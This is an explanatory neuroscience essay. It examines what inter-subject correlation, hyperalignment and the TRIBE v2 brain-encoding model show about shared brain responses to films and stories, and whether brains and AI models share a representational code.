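In 2004, Uri Hasson and colleagues reported that brain activity rises and falls in similar ways in people who watch the same 30-minute film clip. Jääskeläinen, Koskentalo and colleagues summarize that work in *Inter-Subject Synchronization of Prefrontal Cortex Hemodynamic Activity During Natural Viewing* (2008), writing that viewers' activity correlated in the occipital, temporal and parietal lobes but not in most of the frontal lobe. To study viewers who were more involved in the plot, they showed 12 volunteers the first 72 minutes of the film *Crash* outside the scanner and the last 36 minutes inside it. This time, frontal activity also correlated between viewers, especially in the right hemisphere. The two studies used different films and people, so involvement in the plot is only one possible reason for the difference.

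Inter-subject correlations are typically low for small brain regions. *High performers demonstrate greater neural synchrony than low performers across behavioral domains* divided the brain into 268 regions and compared every pair of viewers. The average correlation was 0.062 for a film with sound and 0.038 for one without. The 0.045 assumed for HCP in the earlier examples lies between the two, so it was realistic.

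These averages hide large differences between regions. For the film without sound, correlations ranged from 0.014 to 0.27, and the five highest were all in the primary visual cortex. Whole networks give higher values, probably because averaging over a network removes noise. *Mapping the time-varying functional brain networks in response to naturalistic movie stimuli* reports averages of 0.51 for the auditory network, 0.33 for the visual network and 0.25 for the least consistent higher-order network. This order does not seem to depend much on the film. *Stimulus Selection Influences Prediction of Individual Phenotypes in Naturalistic Conditions* found more variation between people in higher-order regions than in sensory ones across all its clips.

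A film can affect a higher brain area even when viewers' responses there show little agreement. Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, explain that the method detects only the part of the response that people share. If a sad scene affects two viewers at slightly different moments, or reminds one of them of a personal loss, both respond to the film but their signals correlate less. Agreement also extends well beyond sensory areas. When 22 people listened to the same story for *Trait paranoia shapes inter-subject synchrony in brain activity*, their responses were most alike in the auditory cortex and nearby language regions, but also correlated in many frontal and parietal areas.

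Some differences between people are stable. In *Influences of High-Level Features, Gaze, and Scene Transitions*, people watched the same film twice, and one person's two recordings agreed better than recordings from two different people. This could mean that people respond to films in their own ways, or that they respond in the same way but in slightly different places, since different people's brains line up only roughly.

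### The same information in different places

Hyperalignment was designed for the second possibility. In this invented example, two people each have two neighbouring voxels that distinguish dogs from cats, but the voxels' positions are swapped between the two people.

| | Response to dogs (voxel 1, voxel 2) | Response to cats (voxel 1, voxel 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Person B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
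| Average by anatomy | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average after swapping B's voxels | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both brains separate dogs from cats equally well, but their anatomical average doesn't separate them at all. Swapping person B's voxels restores the distinction in the average and leaves the distance between B's two patterns at √2. TRIBE v2's unseen-subject layer matches people by anatomy, so it would learn the third row of the table.

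Real brains are quite similar to this example. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020) review evidence in *Hyperalignment* that the patterns within a small patch of cortex differ from person to person, but the distances between those patterns are very similar. They conclude that people share the information and that each brain lays it out differently at a fine scale. They found this fine structure across the whole cortex, often crossing the borders between named areas, and infer that those borders may matter less for how the brain organizes information than researchers had assumed.

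How well a decoder transfers between people can depend heavily on how their brain responses are matched. In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026), researchers trained a decoder on one person's scans and used it to identify which picture another person had seen. For one pair of people, the decoder picked the right picture 94.0% of the time after alignment and 0.8% of the time without it. For another pair, the figures were 57.1% and 0.2%. The low scores without alignment probably overstate how much accuracy is lost when brains are matched only by anatomy, because the study aligned representations that a model had learned from the scans, and these may not correspond between people even where the brains do.

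According to *Bayesian Functional Registration of fMRI Activation Maps* (2021), hyperalignment may require participants to watch up to two hours of film in the scanner before researchers can align their brains.

### What TRIBE v2 adds

Inter-subject correlation and hyperalignment both require people who have seen or heard the same thing. But TRIBE v2 predicts the shared response to a new film for people who have no stimulus in common with the 25 training participants.

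Part of this success follows from the older findings. If a model can predict how the *Friends* viewers would respond to a new film, and other people respond to that film much as those viewers would, then the model must also predict the other people's responses. The new result is that both conditions hold well enough for this to work across four studies with different films, stories and scanners. Transfer also lets researchers compare groups that have never seen the same material. If a model trained on one group's responses to podcasts predicts another group's responses to a film, the two groups must have something in common.

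### Four explanations for the transfer

People's brains may share a functional organization, with a given patch of cortex doing much the same job in everyone. But three less interesting explanations could account for some or all of the result. A film gives everyone the same light and sound, which could make their sensory responses rise and fall together. Anatomical alignment and smoothing could leave only coarse patterns, which are more likely to be similar across people. And averaging over a group removes differences between its members.

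When a soundtrack gets louder, activity rises in every listener's auditory cortex. A model could score well by tracking such changes without capturing anything about meaning. Tracking them probably explains part of TRIBE v2's score in sensory areas, but it cannot explain agreement in areas that respond to meaning. In the Russian-story experiment, sound alone made listeners respond alike only in the auditory cortex, while responses in higher areas depended on the meaning.

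Even in sensory areas, transfer requires similarly organized brains as well as a common stimulus. If vertex 5,000 responded to speech in one person and to movement in another, the same film would produce unrelated signals there. The localizer tests are the best evidence of how specific the common organization is. In these tests, the response common to all pictures cancels out, and TRIBE v2 still predicted roughly the right areas.

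TRIBE v2 uses fairly coarse brain data. Its vertices lie about 4 millimetres apart, and each signal comes from a ball of tissue with a radius of 3 millimetres. Neighbouring vertices therefore have similar signals, and a model that predicts one correctly will usually predict the next one too. This means that correct predictions at 20,484 vertices amount to far fewer than 20,484 independent successes.

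The patterns do, however, retain detail finer than whole lobes. Strawa found the motion area MT+ in the correct place, and it covers only about 86 of the model's vertices across both hemispheres. For speech, Moussa and Toneva tested whether their own model predicts only a uniform rise and fall across each region. After they subtracted each region's average signal, the model kept some of its advantage over ridge regression. They had already adapted the model to individual listeners, so this result is weaker evidence about zero-shot prediction, and they still list the similarity of neighbouring signals as a limitation.

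Nobody has published such a check for TRIBE v2. A simple one would be to blur its predictions by increasing amounts and score them again each time. If blurring over 10 or 20 millimetres did not change the score, the finer detail in its maps would not be contributing to it.

People share brain maps of pitch and visual position, even though TRIBE v2 doesn't reproduce them. Strawa compared the model with published maps of the average human brain, which exist only because the layout is still visible after different people's brains are anatomically aligned and averaged. TRIBE v2 therefore predicts only part of what people share.

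**Group averaging.** Averaging cannot create a common response, because unrelated signals would average toward a flat line as the group grew, and no model could predict what was left. But it can hide disagreement between viewers. Suppose the film accounts for 20% of the variance in each viewer's signal at some vertex, but raises activity in 60% of viewers when it lowers activity in the other 40%. Averaging 176 viewers cancels most of this response and most of the noise. A perfect prediction of the remaining response would still reach a group correlation of about 0.80, even though 40% of viewers responded in the opposite way.

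Individual scores would reveal the split, because the same prediction would correlate at 0.45 with the majority and at −0.45 with everyone else. The group correlation is therefore good evidence that a common component exists, but not of how large or universal it is. The average may also represent some people better than others. In the study of 268 regions, people who did well on behavioural tests had more similar brain responses than people who did badly.

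Linear models also transfer to new people, in the MIT study of 21 languages and in Zhao and colleagues' tests on HCP viewers. It is still unclear how much of TRIBE v2's transfer is reproduced by the linear baseline of d'Ascoli and colleagues.

All four explanations would allow a linear model to transfer, so this result doesn't help choose between them. But a weighted sum of embeddings and a common brain surface are enough to produce a good part of the transfer, so transfer doesn't depend on the transformer having learned something special about the brain.

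### Prediction works best where people respond alike

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues measured how closely a model's accuracy in each brain region follows how similarly people respond there. They divided the cortex into 1,000 parcels and used the HCP, BOLD Moments and Algonauts data to calculate how consistent each parcel's response was across the training participants. They then tested how well ridge regression predicted each parcel's response in new people. One version used only the film's embeddings, and the other also used the person's recent brain activity.

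The table shows rank correlations across parcels between consistency and prediction accuracy. A value of 1 would mean that both measures rank the parcels in the same order.

| Dataset | People tested | Test material also used in training | Consistency and accuracy, film only | Consistency and accuracy, film and recent activity | Consistency and gain from recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
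| HCP | 32 | 100% | 0.989 | 0.986 | −0.498 |
| BOLD Moments | 10 | 100% | 0.871 | 0.809 | −0.381 |
| Algonauts | 4 | 89.7% | 0.962 | 0.969 | −0.170 |

The parcels that the models predict well are almost exactly those where people respond alike. The negative values in the last column mean that recent brain activity tends to help prediction more where people differ, but this relationship is weaker and varies between people and networks. Zhao and colleagues caution that neither result identifies a biological mechanism.

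The third column explains much of the apparently striking support for a common organization in the fourth. The model was tested on new people but largely familiar films. A model can do well in this test by learning the training viewers' average response to each moment of the film and predicting the same response for the next viewer. Its accuracy in a parcel would then depend on how closely a new viewer follows the average of the others, which is nearly the definition of response consistency. This approach would produce a rank correlation close to 1 without any general knowledge of how films affect brains.

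Another result in the same study fits this suspicion. Zhao and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2's embeddings with raw pixels, which contain no information about objects or events beyond the picture itself. On HCP, the embeddings scored 35% higher than pixels with ridge regression and 13% higher with a retrained TRIBE v2. These gaps are surprisingly small, but almost any input can serve as a lookup key if it identifies the moment in the film. For MIRAGE, the embeddings improved the correlation by only 0.007 on HCP, which has 49 minutes of film, and by 0.084 on Algonauts, which has 63 hours. A long series is harder to memorize than a short film, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

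Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown generalization to unfamiliar stimuli. Their results confirm that people share a response to the same film. Meta's tests also used films that were new to the model, so they are better evidence that a model can predict the response from a film's content.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether each model reproduces functional connectivity, the pattern of which parcels' activity rises and falls together. They correlated the predicted pattern with the one in each new person's scans. The retrained TRIBE v2 scored 0.56 on HCP, 0.18 on BOLD Moments and 0.63 on Algonauts. Ridge regression with the same film embeddings scored 0.59, 0.44 and 0.60. Much of the brain's large-scale pattern can therefore be predicted for a new person without a complex model. These scores are for models trained from scratch on each dataset, so Meta's released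 version could do better.

### Five networks in the output layer

d'Ascoli and colleagues looked for shared structure inside the model itself. The unseen-subject layer is a table of weights with 1,152 rows and 20,484 columns. Each row is a map of the cortex that shows how strongly one of the numbers coming out of the transformer affects each vertex. The researchers applied independent component analysis, a method that describes many overlapping maps as mixtures of a few maps that are as statistically independent as possible. They set the number of components to five.

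They then compared the five maps with maps from NeuroSynth, a tool that combines the results of published brain studies by keyword. The keywords were "primary auditory", "language", "motion", "default network" and "visual". Each component had a high spatial correlation with one of the five networks.

This shows that the model treats vertices in the same network alike. A number from the transformer that raises predicted activity in one part of the language network tends to raise it in the rest of that network, although nobody gave the model a list of networks. Strawa also cited the motion component as one reason to expect moving dots to activate MT+ in the model, and they did.

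As evidence about how the brain works, the result is weak, because almost any well-fitted model would have a similar layer. In ordinary least squares, the weights for vertex v are

wᵥ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀyᵥ

where Z is the table of inputs to the layer and yᵥ is the measured signal at that vertex. If two vertices have the same signal, they get the same weights, whatever Z contains. TRIBE v2's training is more complicated, but the same logic applies. Vertices within a network have similar signals, so the network appears in the weights. Such networks also appear in scans of people who are resting with no film or story, as Damoiseaux and colleagues reported in 2006.

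The choice of five components and five keywords adds some doubt. d'Ascoli and colleagues call these the "top five components", but they note in their methods section that the order of components has no meaning in this analysis. They report no results for four or ten components, which might have merged some networks or split others. Running the same analysis on the linear baseline's output layer and on the average scans would also help. If the same five networks appeared each time, they would come from the data rather than from anything particular to TRIBE v2.

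Moussa and Toneva controlled a similar analysis more carefully. In RABBiT, each brain region has its own query, a list of numbers that determines which moments of the speech that region uses. They started at the primary auditory cortex and moved repeatedly to the unvisited region with the most similar query. The path led through neighbouring auditory areas and the temporal lobe to parietal and frontal language regions, roughly the order in which the brain is thought to process speech. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that order, the path scored 0.950 in the left hemisphere and 0.917 in the right. They also tried all 362,880 ways of assigning the nine queries to the nine regions, and fewer than 0.4% did as well in either hemisphere.

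RABBiT's ordering is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But RABBiT may well learn similar queries for regions with similar signals, so the ordering could still reflect which regions are active together more than the steps the brain takes to understand speech.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

There is strong evidence for the most modest conclusion, that people's brains share a predictable response to films and stories. Studies of inter-subject correlation had already shown that the response is shared, and TRIBE v2 and RABBiT both predict it for new people and new material.

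A stronger conclusion is that people also share a spatial layout, so that the same kind of content activates the same places in different brains. The evidence for this is good at the scale of areas such as MT+ and the face area, and it comes more from localizer and motion tests than from film scores. At a finer scale, hyperalignment research suggests that layouts differ from person to person. TRIBE v2 cannot show how much they differ, because its zero-shot prediction uses the same layout for everyone.

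The strongest possible conclusion is that human brains share a code, or a way of computing, that resembles the one in AI models. Meta's description of TRIBE v2 as a "digital twin of human neural activity" can suggest this, since people expect a twin to work like the original. This claim is separate from the claim of a shared layout, because two brains could use the same code in different places, as in the example with dogs and cats, or have the same layout but compute in a way unlike any current AI model.

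### Do brains and AI models use a similar code?

The best argument in favour is that the embeddings of Llama, Wav2Vec-Bert and V-JEPA 2 predict the responses of people in scanners, often through little more than a weighted sum, even though nobody designed these models to resemble a brain. They were trained on text, sound and video. One explanation is that any system that learns to interpret the same world ends up representing it in similar ways. d'Ascoli and colleagues write of a "striking convergence" between deep neural networks and the primate brain.

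Research on communication gives this idea some support. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) recorded brain activity in people telling stories and in others listening to them. The researchers estimated which part of a speaker's brain activity language features could explain, used that part to predict activity in 190 regions of the listeners' brains, and tested the predictions on held-out stories. This method focuses on what speaker and listener share, and the researchers conclude that language models converge with it selectively. The cross-language results also lend the idea some support, because language models that give translated sentences similar embeddings also transfer best between listeners of different languages.

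But a model can predict brain activity without encoding information the way the brain does. When a film character speaks, words appear in the transcript, lips move on the screen and the camera often shows a face. A text embedding could therefore predict activity in an area that responds only to moving lips. With more than a thousand numbers for every half-second, a model can use many such correlations.

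A mathematical argument makes the problem more general. Consider a simple network with two layers that turns an input x into an output W₂W₁x. Its internal representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, another network can use the layers AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹. Its output is the same for every input:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Its internal representation is Ah, which can look very different from h. Conversely, two networks can have the same internal representation and use it to compute different things.

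*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses small linear networks to examine what it means when one network's representation linearly predicts another's. The predictions were only slightly better between networks that computed the same function than between networks that computed different ones. Whether a representation was specialized for its task or kept general information about the input mattered more. Brains are far more complex, but high predictivity was a poor guide to shared function even in this simple case. Llama's embeddings are very general, which might be why they predict brain activity well.

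The choice of AI model also affects the scores less than one would expect if accurate prediction meant that a model works like the brain. RABBiT has no language model, but it predicts activity in frontal language areas about as well as TRIBE v2. When Moussa and Toneva replaced its speech model with a different one more than three times as large, the scores barely changed. If different models predict the same signal equally well, one cannot tell from their scores which of them, if any, works like the brain.

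Stricter controls can remove much of the apparent agreement. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) tested language-model features on three sets of electrical or magnetic brain recordings. Only 67 of 432 results passed their matched controls, none of them from the magnetic recordings. Before the controls, 5,541 of 11,232 scores (49%) were positive, about what chance would produce. These recordings track brain activity at a much finer timescale than fMRI and are harder to predict, so the figures don't carry over to TRIBE v2, but they do show why a positive score needs a well-chosen comparison.

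fMRI itself limits what any prediction can reveal about computation. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the same neural activity generally produced a signal that stayed predictable for longer when the blood response was slower, so predictability depends partly on blood flow. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, points out that models like TRIBE v2 don't directly explain how receptors, the balance between excitation and inhibition, or the connections between regions generate the activity they predict.

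The same review describes a model that Wang and colleagues trained on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The model's core, which is the same for all the animals, transferred to new mice with little additional training and predicted responses to kinds of stimuli missing from the training data. This suggests that brains can share predictable structure at the level of neurons too. But the model learned its core from mouse neurons, so its success doesn't show that brains resemble AI models trained on text or video.

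d'Ascoli and colleagues themselves reject the simplest version of a shared code. In an appendix, they write that linear encoding models assume a linear relationship between the representations of AI models and brains, and that this is "known not to be true". If a nonlinear transformation has to connect the two, they could still have much in common, but part of the match then comes from the transformation, which the researchers fitted to brain scans.

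A better test would leave out the fitted weights. Haxby and colleagues define the information in a patch of cortex by the distances between its patterns of activity. Researchers could measure how far apart an AI model places a few hundred new scenes and compare those distances with the distances between people's brain responses to the same scenes. They could choose scenes whose distances differ between AI models, such as two that are nearly identical in one model and very different in another. If a model's distances matched the human ones on such scenes in several people, that would be much better evidence for a similar code than a high score on another film.
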